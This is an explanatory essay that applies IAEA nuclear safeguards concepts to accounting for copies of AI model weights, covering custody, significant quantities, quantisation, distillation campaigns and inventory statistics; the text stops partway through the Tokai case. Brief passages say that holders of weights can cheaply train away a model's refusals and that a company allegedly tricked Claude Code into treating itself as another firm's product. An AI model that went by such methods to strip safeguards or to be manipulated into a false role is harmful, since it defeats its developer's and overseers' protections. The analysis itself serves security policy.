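# Nuclear safeguards concepts applied to copies of AI model weights

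## How do nuclear safeguards work, and what is a copy of model weights?

Nuclear safeguards are the technical measures that the intergovernmental International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states keep their promises about nuclear material. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to make them. Such a state may still run reactors and the plants that make their fuel, and some of the material in those plants could, with more work, be used in a bomb. The state therefore keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and IAEA inspectors check the accounts.

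Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model, stored in one or more files. Anyone who has the files and enough computers can run the model, with or without the developer's consent. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" suggest that someone could keep accounts of these files, much as states do for uranium. The difficulty is that copying a file leaves the original in place, so checking the inventory would not reveal the copy as it would reveal a missing drum of uranium. Following some actual nuclear material through the system makes it easier to judge how much safeguards depend on detecting missing material.

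### One batch of uranium

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. (The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states only offer facilities voluntarily, and the IAEA chooses among them.) According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the state's first report on all its nuclear material is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The state also gives the IAEA design information for each plant, including its layout and the route that material takes through it. The IAEA uses this information to draw the boundaries of material balance areas, which are areas where every transfer in and out, and the stock inside, can be determined.

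Suppose a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride arrives at a plant that makes reactor fuel. It holds 1,500 kg of uranium, 4% of which is the isotope uranium-235. The operator records it in the books as a batch, which is a portion of material described by a single set of measurements. The entry lists 1,500,000 grams of uranium, 60,000 grams of uranium-235, and an identifier that no other batch in the area has at that time.

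The cylinder arrives at a key measurement point, a place where the material is in a measurable form. The operator weighs the cylinder and compares the result with the shipper's figure. In an example from the IAEA glossary, the shipper puts 100 kg in a drum, the receiver finds 95 kg, and the books record a shipper/receiver difference of 5 kg. The state reports the receipt within 30 days of the end of the month. IAEA staff in Vienna match the receipt against the sender's reported shipment, and twice a year they tell the state which transfers they could not match.

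Inside the plant, the batch stops being a single identifiable item. Workers turn the gas into powder and press the powder into pellets, about 250,000 of them if each holds six grams of uranium. Nobody numbers the pellets. Some powder becomes scrap, and some stays behind in pipes and filters, where the operator can often only estimate the amount. Workers then load the pellets into metal tubes and bundle the tubes into fuel assemblies. The batch makes roughly three assemblies for a large pressurised-water reactor, and each can again be identified individually.

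The IAEA classifies facilities by the form of their material. In an item facility, such as most reactors and fuel stores, material stays in identifiable units that nobody opens. Inspectors count the units, read their identifiers and check that they are intact, and any difference between the stock and the books must be explained. In a bulk facility, where material is loose, inspectors have to make independent measurements, and every measurement has an error. The measured stock therefore nearly always differs from the books, even when the operator is honest. This difference is called material unaccounted for. A fuel fabrication plant handles material in both forms, so the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Fuel Fabrication Plants* (2017) treats bulk processing and the storage of finished assemblies separately, and the agency can draw separate balance areas around them.

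The operator takes a physical inventory of all the nuclear material in the area, often once a year, and inspectors come at the same time or shortly after. They first compare the accounting records with the operating records, and both with the state's reports, to calculate how much material should be there. They then check the material itself by counting, weighing, taking radiation readings and sending small samples to a laboratory. Inspectors may also come at short notice between these visits. Some operators post daily figures to a secure electronic mailbox, so an inspector who arrives unexpectedly can compare the plant with what the operator has already declared.

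The finished assemblies go to a reactor, which is another balance area with its own accounts. There some of the uranium fissions and some turns into plutonium, and the operator calculates both amounts from the power the reactor has produced. The material can stay in the accounts for decades. It is removed when another state takes over responsibility for it, or when the IAEA determines that it is used up, too diluted to matter or practicably irrecoverable. Other provisions cover material that goes into non-nuclear products.

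### Correctness and completeness

The checks in that story test whether a declaration is correct, meaning accurate about the material it covers. A state could pass them all and still have a second plant that it never mentioned. The other property is completeness, which means that the state has declared everything it had to.

*Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson) describes inspectors' work before 1991 as essentially checking the accuracy of accounting reports, plant by plant. The discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme then showed how much a state could do outside its declared plants. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, though in each case outsiders discovered the programme, or the state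 gave it up, before it had produced a weapon.

The IAEA already had a legal basis for looking further but lacked the means. In *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level*, the IAEA (2013) interprets the comprehensive agreements as giving it both the right and the obligation to verify the correctness and completeness of states' declarations. In 1997 it adopted a model additional protocol, under which a state declares far more, including fuel-cycle research and exports of certain equipment, and lets inspectors into more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours' notice. Inspectors also use open sources, satellite images and, as Baker notes, tips from national intelligence agencies.

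Completeness is a different kind of finding from correctness, because inspectors can weigh a declared cylinder but have no instrument to show that there are no undeclared ones. According to Bytchkov and Carlson's reconstruction of the logic, inspectors rely on the hypothesis that a state that breaks its agreement will cause anomalies, either physical or in the information about it, which they should be able to detect. If they find none after a serious search, they may conclude that the state is complying. This conclusion is only as good as the search, and the search needs help from the state under suspicion. According to an IAEA discussion of the problem, nobody can deal with completeness effectively without a high level of such cooperation.

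*Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, gives 2024 figures for 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of them. For 61, it could conclude this only about declared material. The agency was not yet able to give the wider assurance for those 61 states, which does not mean they are hiding something.

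### What the accounting relies on

Accounts of this kind work because uranium and plutonium have some convenient properties. The first is that chemical and physical processing doesn't destroy their atoms, so when workers turn uranium gas into powder and then into pellets, all the uranium is still somewhere. Nuclear reactions and radioactive decay do change the amount, but physicists can calculate by how much. For example, half of any stock of plutonium-241 decays in 14.35 years, and accountants adjust for this. If the stock is short by more than decay and measurement error can explain, material has gone somewhere else.

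Second, a given kilogram of nuclear material is in one place at a time, so it makes sense to match shipments with receipts. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. Because the borrowed material is then missing from the other plant, inspectors who visited both on the same day would catch this.

The material is also hard to make. Baker says that getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step towards a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple, and gives this as a major reason why verification centres on the material. A state that has lost track of some plutonium cannot quickly make more to replace it, and a thief who has taken some cannot multiply it. The material also emits radiation, which helps inspectors tell a real fuel assembly from a dummy without opening it. Radiation helps much less in finding a hidden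 plant, because a detector has to be fairly close.

### The weights file

A modern AI model is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The calculation consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are called parameters, or weights. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs are right. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The result is a set of very large tables of numbers, with no list of facts or rules that a person could read.

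The size of the file is simple arithmetic. With $N$ parameters and $b$ bytes for each,

$$\text{file size in bytes} \approx N \times b.$$

A trillion parameters at one byte (eight bits) each make a file of about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The developer can also lower $b$, the number of bits per parameter, after training. This is called quantisation, and it shrinks the file but somewhat reduces performance.

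| Bits per parameter | Bytes | 70 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 280 gigabytes | 4 terabytes |
| 16 | 2 | 140 gigabytes | 2 terabytes |
| 8 | 1 | 70 gigabytes | 1 terabyte |
| 4 | 0.5 | 35 gigabytes | 0.5 terabytes |

The file does nothing by itself. To run it, someone needs a description of how the tables fit together, a program that carries out the calculation, and a tokeniser, which cuts text into the units that the model takes as input. For many models these are small and easy to replace, but a developer may keep an unusual design secret, and a thief would then want that too. Running the model also requires expensive hardware. For it to run at a useful speed, the weights have to be in the fast memory of the chips that do the calculation. If each chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, a one-terabyte model needs at least ten chips, plus some more for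 each user's working data. Someone with fewer chips can load the weights piece by piece from slower storage, but each answer then takes much longer.

A computer copies a file of model weights by reading each bit and writing the same bit elsewhere. This leaves the original unchanged and produces an identical file, so neither file is more the real model than the other. A developer cannot simply forbid copying, because a server copies the weights from storage into memory every time it starts the model. A developer with many customers runs many such copies at once, and also keeps backups and versions saved during training.

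Unlike uranium, model weights are not conserved, can be in more than one place at a time, and emit no radiation. They share uranium's difficulty of manufacture only in part, because the first copy of a frontier model is about as hard to make as anything in computing, but a second copy costs almost nothing.

In one respect the file is easier to check than any fuel assembly. It resembles an item more than bulk material, since a program can compute from all its bits a short number called a hash, and two files with the same hash are for practical purposes identical. An inspector who compares hashes has no measurement error to worry about. So for the files that a developer declares, correctness could be nearly perfect. Completeness is where the trouble lies, because the hash of a declared file is the same whether or not there is another copy in a different country. (A thief can also round the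 numbers slightly. This gives a new hash and almost the same model.)

### Diversion and theft

IAEA inspectors look for diversion of nuclear material by the state itself. The IAEA glossary defines diversion under a comprehensive safeguards agreement as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons or "for purposes unknown". Because the definition includes unknown purposes, inspectors don't have to prove what the state meant to do with the material. The state also does its own accounting, so inspectors have to allow for false records, tampering with cameras, and dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones. They therefore insist on taking their own measurements.

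The IAEA's *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes* (2015) makes each state responsible for nuclear security on its territory, including protection against theft, and the operator is ultimately responsible for protecting the material. The adversaries are outsiders and insiders. Insiders, who can include a facility manager, have authorised access, some knowledge of the plant and time to act. The operator protects the material with guards and barriers (physical protection) and with its own accounts, which should show where each quantity is, trigger an alarm when something has moved without permission, and make it possible to determine afterwards how much is gone.

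The same ledger is used to detect both theft and diversion, but with opposite assumptions about whether the state is honest. A state that has been robbed wants to know about the loss and has a duty to report it, whereas a state that is diverting material wants the ledger to balance so that the loss stays hidden. In the IAEA's bookkeeping, theft is reported as "other loss", with the code LA.

The corresponding cases for weights are a holder that secretly passes on a copy and a holder whose copy is stolen. In the first case, a developer might give the file to an undeclared partner, or a government that had agreed to keep a model inside certain data centres might also send it to a military laboratory. In the second, the thieves might be hackers, foreign intelligence services, or employees who have a grudge or want to sell the file. Security teams mainly try to prevent the second case, using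 tools such as access logs and alarms that the developer itself controls. An outside inspector worried about the first case could not trust those logs without checking them independently.

The word "removal" also doesn't fit model weights, because a holder that passes on a copy still has the original. It doesn't need to borrow a replacement or build a dummy, and it can still show the inspector every file it declared. If the copy later turns up abroad, the holder can say it was stolen. A state whose plutonium turned up abroad could say the same, but a thief would have had to take a physical object out of the facility, and the state's stock would be short by a specific amount, perhaps from a known date.

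### Three situations of custody

How much any safeguards method can do for weights depends on where the copies are, and three situations need to be kept apart.

In the first situation, all copies are in controlled custody, meaning that each is on known devices under a known holder's control. A developer may run thousands of copies in several countries, some on rented machines, and still be in this situation. Millions of people can also use the model over the internet without changing this, because they send questions and get back answers while the file stays on the server.

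In the second case, a few holders have an escaped copy, meaning a usable copy outside controlled custody. The typical holder would be a spy agency that has stolen a rival's model. It has reasons to keep the file to itself, since its advantage shrinks as others get it. The developer's own copies are as secure as before, but that offers little reassurance once another copy has escaped. The holders might agree or be forced to delete the file, but others might not be able to confirm that they had done so.

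The third situation is public release, where anyone can download the file. Some developers publish weights on purpose, and a leak can have the same effect. The holders can no longer keep other people out, which separates this from the second situation more than the number of holders does. A single holder can move a model from the second situation to the third by posting the file publicly, and the others have no way to stop it.

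These situations describe the actual state of the copies, which may differ from what anyone's records show. A developer can sincerely report that all its copies are in custody even though one escaped months earlier.

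## How much of a model counts as a significant quantity?

An escaped copy has to be usable to count as one, so a regime for weights would need to decide how much of a file a thief can have before it matters. Nuclear inspectors face a similar question, because small amounts of material go astray all the time as residue in pipes and filters. They answer it with the significant quantity (SQ), which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". These are the current values:

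| Material | Category | One significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | Direct use | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | Direct use | 8 kg |
| High-enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | Direct use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched uranium (less than 20%) | Indirect use | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | Indirect use | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium, or thorium | Indirect use | 20 tonnes |

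The cylinder of uranium enriched to 4% from the previous section held 60 kg of uranium-235, or 0.8 SQ. A state would have to divert that whole cylinder and a quarter of another to reach one SQ.

### What the number is for

The significant quantity includes an allowance for material a bomb-maker would lose in conversion and manufacturing. It differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, which depends on the metal's shape, density and surroundings. A bare sphere of weapon-grade uranium becomes critical at roughly 50 kg, about twice the significant quantity, but a bomb that compresses the metal with explosives needs much less.

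Inspectors use the SQ to plan their work. At a given plant, they want to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one SQ or more since the last physical inventory. This goal determines how many items they check and how accurately they have to measure. It covers slow diversion as well as sudden diversion, since a state that took 700 grams of plutonium a month would have 8.4 kg after a year.

Some critics think the values are much too high. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that the values for plutonium and high-enriched uranium should fall by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg and 3 kg. Cochran repeats the argument in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) and gives NRDC's estimates of what a bomb requires. For a yield of 20 kilotons, about that of the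 Nagasaki bomb, a state with low technical capability would need 6 kg of plutonium or 16 kg of high-enriched uranium, and a highly capable state would need 3 kg or 5 kg. For one kiloton, the highly capable state would need 1 kg of plutonium. If these estimates are right, even a state with low technical capability could build a 20-kiloton bomb with less than one SQ, provided it wasted little material.

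The reply is that the SQ is a planning convention. Cochran himself records that the expert group that recommended the detection goals in 1977 described its numbers as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and that the IAEA accepted them on those terms. This answers the charge that the IAEA has certified 7 kg of plutonium as harmless, but inspectors who plan to catch a loss of 8 kg may well miss a loss of 4 kg. But a lower SQ would require more inspections and more precise measurements, and a plant that handles loose plutonium may be unable to measure that precisely.

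The values also don't correspond to equal numbers of bombs. Cochran calculates that 375 kg of uranium at 20% enrichment, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235, would yield 79 to 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium after further enrichment, or about three SQs. The IAEA can presumably tolerate the larger figure for low-enriched uranium because a state would still need an enrichment plant and some months to enrich the material further.

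### Usefulness against the share of the file

The number of bombs that could be made from diverted plutonium rises in steps. It stays at zero for the first few kilograms, reaches one somewhere below 8 kg if the critics are right, and rises by one with each further amount of the same size.

A partial copy of a model's weights is almost useless until it is nearly complete. Its usefulness then rises steeply and levels off once the copy is complete. Partial copies are of little use because a large language model is a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer takes as its input the numbers that the layer below produced. A thief with only the first half of the layers can compute some intermediate numbers but lacks the part of the model that would turn them into words.

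Pieces of a model file also aren't interchangeable in the way that amounts of plutonium are. Two smugglers with 4 kg of plutonium each have one SQ between them, wherever they got it, but two hackers who have each taken the same half of a file have only that half between them.

A second copy of a model's weights gives its holder nothing except a backup. The holder can answer more questions at once by running the model on more chips, but can load the weights onto all of them from the first copy. A second copy matters a great deal if it goes to someone who didn't have one. So if a safeguards regime kept a running total at all, it would have to count holders rather than copies.

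On this simple picture the significant quantity of a model is one complete copy. The trouble is with "complete".

The number of bytes is a poor measure of a significant quantity (SQ), because quantisation shrinks a model without removing any parameters. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 0.5 terabytes at 4 bits. If a regime defined one SQ of this model as 2 terabytes, or even as 1 terabyte to be cautious, a thief with 0.5 terabytes would be well under the limit. Those 0.5 terabytes could be a quarter of the parameters at 16 bits, which is nearly worthless, or all of the parameters at 4 bits, which may be worth nearly as much as the original model.

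It may seem surprising that a model survives this treatment, since four bits can distinguish only 16 values. The usual trick is to divide the parameters into small groups and store a separate scale for each group, so that the 16 values cover whatever range that group needs. With 32 parameters in a group and an 8-bit scale, the average cost is

$$\frac{32 \times 4 + 8}{32} = 4.25 \text{ bits per parameter.}$$

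OpenAI used a format like this for most of the weights in gpt-oss-120b, a model of about 117 billion parameters that it published in August 2025. The model fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and OpenAI reported scores close to those of o4-mini, one of its commercial models at the time. So a model can perform well at four bits. This is weaker evidence about how well a stolen model would perform, because OpenAI prepared gpt-oss-120b for that format during training, and a thief who compresses a 16-bit file afterwards may lose more performance. The losses also tend to grow quickly below four bits. To be safe, a safeguards regime would still have to count a 4-bit version as a copy of the model.

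An incomplete copy of a model may still be usable, which also makes the threshold hard to set. Developers sometimes remove layers from a finished model so that it costs less to run, and with some retraining the shortened model can keep much of its ability. A thief whose download stopped at 90% might repair the gap in a similar way, given enough chips and suitable training data. How well this works would depend on which 10% was missing. Some tiny parts of the file affect every calculation, but in models that send each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks ("experts"), losing one expert might spoil only some answers. A single percentage would therefore not be the right threshold for all models.

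Small add-on files are worse for any threshold based on size. A developer who wants to give an existing model a new skill can leave its weights alone and train a compact correction to them. Suppose one table in the model has $d$ rows and $d$ columns. The correction can take the form of two thin tables, one with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and the other with $r$ rows and $d$ columns, which the computer multiplies together and adds to the original. The correction then has $2dr$ numbers instead of $d^2$. With $d = 8{,}192$ and $r = 16$,

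$$\frac{2dr}{d^2} = \frac{2r}{d} = \frac{1}{256}.$$

The add-on is less than half a percent of the size of the model it modifies, and it does nothing without that model. But if anyone can download the original model, a thief who takes the add-on has taken everything that was secret.

The IAEA handles this sort of dependence by planning for the worst case. When it estimates how quickly a state could turn diverted material into bomb components, it assumes that the state already has the necessary facilities, has tested the processes, and has built every non-nuclear part of the weapon, though a real state may lack some of these. The corresponding assumption for weights would be that the thief has enough chips, the software to run the model, and every published model and earlier leak. One SQ would then be any set of files from which such a thief could recover most of the model's ability, perhaps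 after some retraining. This definition covers the 4-bit copy, the repaired copy and the add-on, but it is much harder to apply than "8 kg" because someone would have to test what the thief could recover.

### The kind of model instead of the amount

If a holder effectively has either the whole model or nothing, an inspector can't use the amount lost to judge which losses are serious. The seriousness depends on what the model can do. Losing a complete copy of a small model that translates menus matters less than losing a complete copy of the best model in the world.

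Nuclear safeguards also distinguish material by kind. Direct-use material can go into a bomb without transmutation (changing one isotope into another in a reactor) or further enrichment, while indirect-use material has to go through one of those steps first. The IAEA also has a unit, the effective kilogram, that combines kind and amount. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment:

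$$\text{effective kilograms} = m \times e^2.$$

The 1,500 kg of uranium in the cylinder, enriched to 4%, contains 60 kg of uranium-235 and counts as $1{,}500 \times 0.04^2 = 2.4$ effective kilograms. At 90% enrichment, the same 60 kg of uranium-235 would be in about 67 kg of uranium and count as 54 effective kilograms. In a similar formula for a model, the mass term $m$ would be one for a usable copy and zero otherwise, so the result for a usable copy would depend only on $e$, the counterpart of enrichment.

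The distinction between direct-use and indirect-use material applies fairly well to models. A model that can already help someone carry out a serious attack resembles direct-use material. A strong general model that would need further training for that purpose resembles indirect-use material such as low-enriched uranium, and a regime might monitor it less closely. A model that has the dangerous knowledge but refuses to share it should count as direct use. The IAEA classes the plutonium in spent fuel as direct-use material even though it is mixed with intensely radioactive waste, which makes it hard to extract. A model's refusals are a much weaker barrier, because someone who has the weights can usually remove the refusals through further training at little cost.

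Some developers already sort their models in roughly this way. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has two levels, High and Critical, for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. A regime could adopt similar thresholds and count only the weights of models above them. Developers have to run the tests anyway, and the tests give the yes or no for each model that a ledger entry requires.

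These thresholds have a serious weakness as a basis for safeguards, though. A developer writes its own threshold, tests its own model against it and can revise it later. A state under safeguards also does its own measurements, but it doesn't choose the categories, and inspectors can take a sample and measure again. Moving the tests to an independent body would solve only part of this. Enrichment is a physical property, so two competent laboratories should get nearly the same figure for the same sample, but a model's measured ability depends on how the testers phrase their requests, which tools they give it and how long they let it work. If the model fails a test, a thief with more patience might still get it to succeed.

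A regime could respond by setting its capability threshold below the level that people fear. The line for high-enriched uranium is similarly set at 20%, well below the roughly 90% that weapon designers prefer. But more models would then exceed the threshold, and it would need frequent revision. A kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous as it was in 1977, whereas a model that was alarming two years ago may now be no better than one that anyone can download, which leaves little reason to account for its copies.

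Training computation would be easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. An inspector could check a developer's reported total against records of its chips. However, training computation is only loosely related to ability, especially for a model that learned much of what it can do from another model.

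### Distillation

That kind of learning is called distillation. A developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model (the teacher), collects the answers, and trains another model (the student) on them. If $x_i$ is a question and $y_i$ is the teacher's answer, the training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

which means making the teacher's answers as probable as possible for the student. The student can be smaller than the teacher and have a different design. Its file will not resemble the teacher's, and no part of the teacher's weights has to leave the server.

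Most distillation is routine. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) points out that the big developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions, such as Google's Gemini Flash models. Academics also distil commercial models for research. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's models at scale and against the competitor's terms of use.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April 2026 memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of this. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba,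 MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies, "likely with Chinese government awareness", have used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

The agencies allege that DeepSeek used American models to generate training data for its R1 and V3 models, and that its published training cost of $5.6 million therefore leaves out the true cost of that data. They also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and that MiniMax tried to trick the programming assistant Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product. The companies allegedly used a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", to get around regional restrictions,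 and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

Some details deserve caution. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it used includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1. Later updates to V3 might explain part of the mismatch. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published for anyone to use. None of this refutes the main claim, but it suggests that the lists mix rather different kinds of activity.

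Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, reports for Bloomberg that none of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment. China's commerce ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, according to a statement translated in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). It added that American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry had responded similarly to the earlier accusations about Kimi K3. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), it flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that the practice was widespread in both countries. Engadget's *US authorities accuse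 Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American* (2026) gives some support to the claim that the practice is widespread, noting OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI. Even if distillation is common, that doesn't settle whether these six companies used false identities to do it.

*U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports counts published by Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot from May to July 2026, and more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. The periods differ, so daily rates are a fairer comparison: about 1.6 million for Alibaba, 250,000 for Moonshot and 860,000 for DeepSeek. Anthropic, the victim, made these attributions itself, and a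 count of exchanges doesn't measure how much the student models learned from them.

With distillation, the amount matters again, but there is no natural threshold. A student model presumably improves a little with each batch of answers, and by less each time. Nobody has shown how many exchanges it takes to transfer a given ability, and the number probably depends on the questions and on how good the student already was. In a technical report that Lawfare quotes, DeepSeek put its V4 model about three to six months behind the best models. If the agencies are right about the scale of the copying, it has not been enough for DeepSeek to catch up, although the company was also short of chips.

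A billion tokens of English text take up about 4 gigabytes, less than half a percent of the size of a one-terabyte model, and the developer sells this text as its product. Buyers could use it to train another model, whereas nobody can extract plutonium from the electricity that a nuclear operator sells. An inspector who compared the hash of every declared file would still find them all unchanged, and the developer could truthfully report that every copy of the weights was in controlled custody.

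Developers can watch their customers for signs of distillation. The agencies recommend looking for accounts that reach maximum usage immediately, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs, such as round-the-clock usage without human pauses. Developers can also give suspected distillers subtly altered answers, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them. Anthropic claims, according to EconoTimes, that its new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to harvest. This result is early and self-reported, and the safeguards can't undo what student models have already learned. A student model that has crossed a capability threshold would belong in the safeguards accounts as a new model, whatever it learned from, and inspectors would depend on its owner to declare it.

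## Would an inventory reveal that weights had been copied?

Once a regime has decided which models to account for, its inspectors need a way to tell whether anyone has taken a copy. They could start with a physical inventory, as nuclear inspectors do. Counting files would be far more accurate than measuring plutonium, but it would still miss a stolen copy.

### The material balance

Inspectors calculate material unaccounted for (MUF), the gap between the books and the measured stock, with a simple equation:

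$$\text{MUF} = (P_B + X - Y) - P_E$$

$P_B$ is the opening stock at the last physical inventory, $X$ is everything added since then, $Y$ is everything removed, and $P_E$ is the closing stock at the next inventory. The sum in brackets is the recorded stock. If MUF is positive, some material seems to be missing, and if it is negative, there seems to be more material than was recorded.

If a store begins the year with 200 fuel assemblies, receives 40 and ships out 30, its books will show 210. If inspectors count 209, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is one assembly. MUF should be zero in an item facility like this one, where inspectors only have to count, and the IAEA treats any other value as a sign of a problem, such as an accounting mistake.

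In a bulk facility, each of the four terms has a measurement error. The IAEA combines these uncertainties into a standard deviation for the whole balance, $\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$. If the errors are independent of each other, the formula is

$$\sigma_{\text{MUF}} = \sqrt{\sigma_{P_B}^2 + \sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_{P_E}^2}.$$

Some of the errors are random and partly cancel out when the operator repeats the measurement. Others are systematic, such as those from a scale that always reads 0.1% too heavy, and repeating the measurement doesn't reduce them.

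The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects when different kinds of plant close their material balance. It is 0.3% for plants that make uranium fuel, 0.5% for those that make plutonium fuel, 1% for those that separate plutonium from spent fuel, and 25% for waste stores. Even a small percentage can be a lot of material at a large plant. A plant that turns 500 tonnes of uranium a year into fuel would have a $\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$ of 1,500 kg, which is as much uranium as the cylinder in the earlier example contained.

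### Missed losses and false alarms

The problem is worse for plutonium, because a bomb needs so little of it. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) quotes an example from Shirley Johnson, who once led the IAEA's safeguards project at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan. A plant of that size is meant to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1% of which is plutonium, so it would separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. At the expected uncertainty of 1%, $\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$ is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

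Inspectors have to set the alarm threshold for MUF above zero, because MUF is above zero about half the time in an honest plant. A lower threshold catches more real losses but also leads them to accuse honest operators more often. The expert group behind the IAEA's detection goals recommended a detection probability of at least 90% to 95%, with a false alarm rate below 5%.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution. To keep false alarms at 5%, inspectors need a threshold of $1.645\,\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$, which is about 132 kg here. A real loss of exactly 132 kg would exceed the threshold only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to push the result down as up. To be 95% sure of an alarm, the loss has to be another $1.645\,\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$ above the threshold:

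$$L_{95} = (1.645 + 1.645) \times 80 \text{ kg} \approx 263 \text{ kg}.$$

That is about 33 significant quantities. For smaller losses, the same assumptions give these chances of an alarm:

| Plutonium missing over the year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 kg | 5% (false alarm) |
| 8 kg (one significant quantity) | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 200 kg | 80% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

If a state took enough plutonium for one bomb, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to 6%. Kuperman and colleagues give a slightly lower detectable loss of 246 kg for a plant that processes 800 tonnes of fuel. That figure fits the same formula if the fuel contains about 7,500 kg of plutonium.

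Lowering the false alarm rate makes small losses harder to detect. The IAEA glossary gives 1% as an example of a suitable false alarm rate. At 1%, the threshold in this plant would rise to 186 kg, and the loss that inspectors could detect with 95% probability would rise to about 318 kg.

Measurements would have to be far more precise to detect a loss of 8 kg with a 95% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm. $\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$ would have to fall to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plutonium that passes through the plant. Johnson acknowledged in 2006 that even an overall uncertainty of 0.7% to 0.8% at Rokkasho would leave the IAEA far from its goal.

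Closing the balance more often also reduces the uncertainty, because less material passes through in each period. About 154 kg would go through this plant in a week, and 1% of that is 1.5 kg. Inspectors could then detect an abrupt loss of about 5 kg, leaving aside the error in measuring what is still in the pipes. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, as Kuperman and colleagues point out, so in practice the operator has to estimate much of the stock with instruments while the plant is running. One such system at Rokkasho had a reported uncertainty of 6%.

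A state that understood these numbers could exploit them. The operator could remove some material without falsifying the records, hoping that inspectors will attribute the gap to measurement error, which the IAEA calls diversion into MUF. The operator could instead falsify the records to show no gap, but some containers would then hold less than recorded, and inspectors could detect this by measuring them. Either way, material is missing, and a precise enough instrument would detect the loss. The IAEA supplements accounting with other measures, such as cameras, seals and short-notice inspections, because accounting alone cannot detect the loss of one significant quantity at a large plant.

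### Tokai and THORP

Two cases show what happens when a real plant has a large gap in its accounts. The details come from Kuperman and colleagues, who argue against building more such plants until safeguards improve.

In 1988, Japan opened a plant at Tokai to make reactor fuel from a mixture of plutonium and uranium oxides. Operators soon noticed that plutonium powder was getting stuck in the gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures where the plant handled the material. The plant's operator, PNC, worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on a system to measure this residue from outside the gloveboxes. The system was imprecise, with an overall measurement uncertainty of about 15%.

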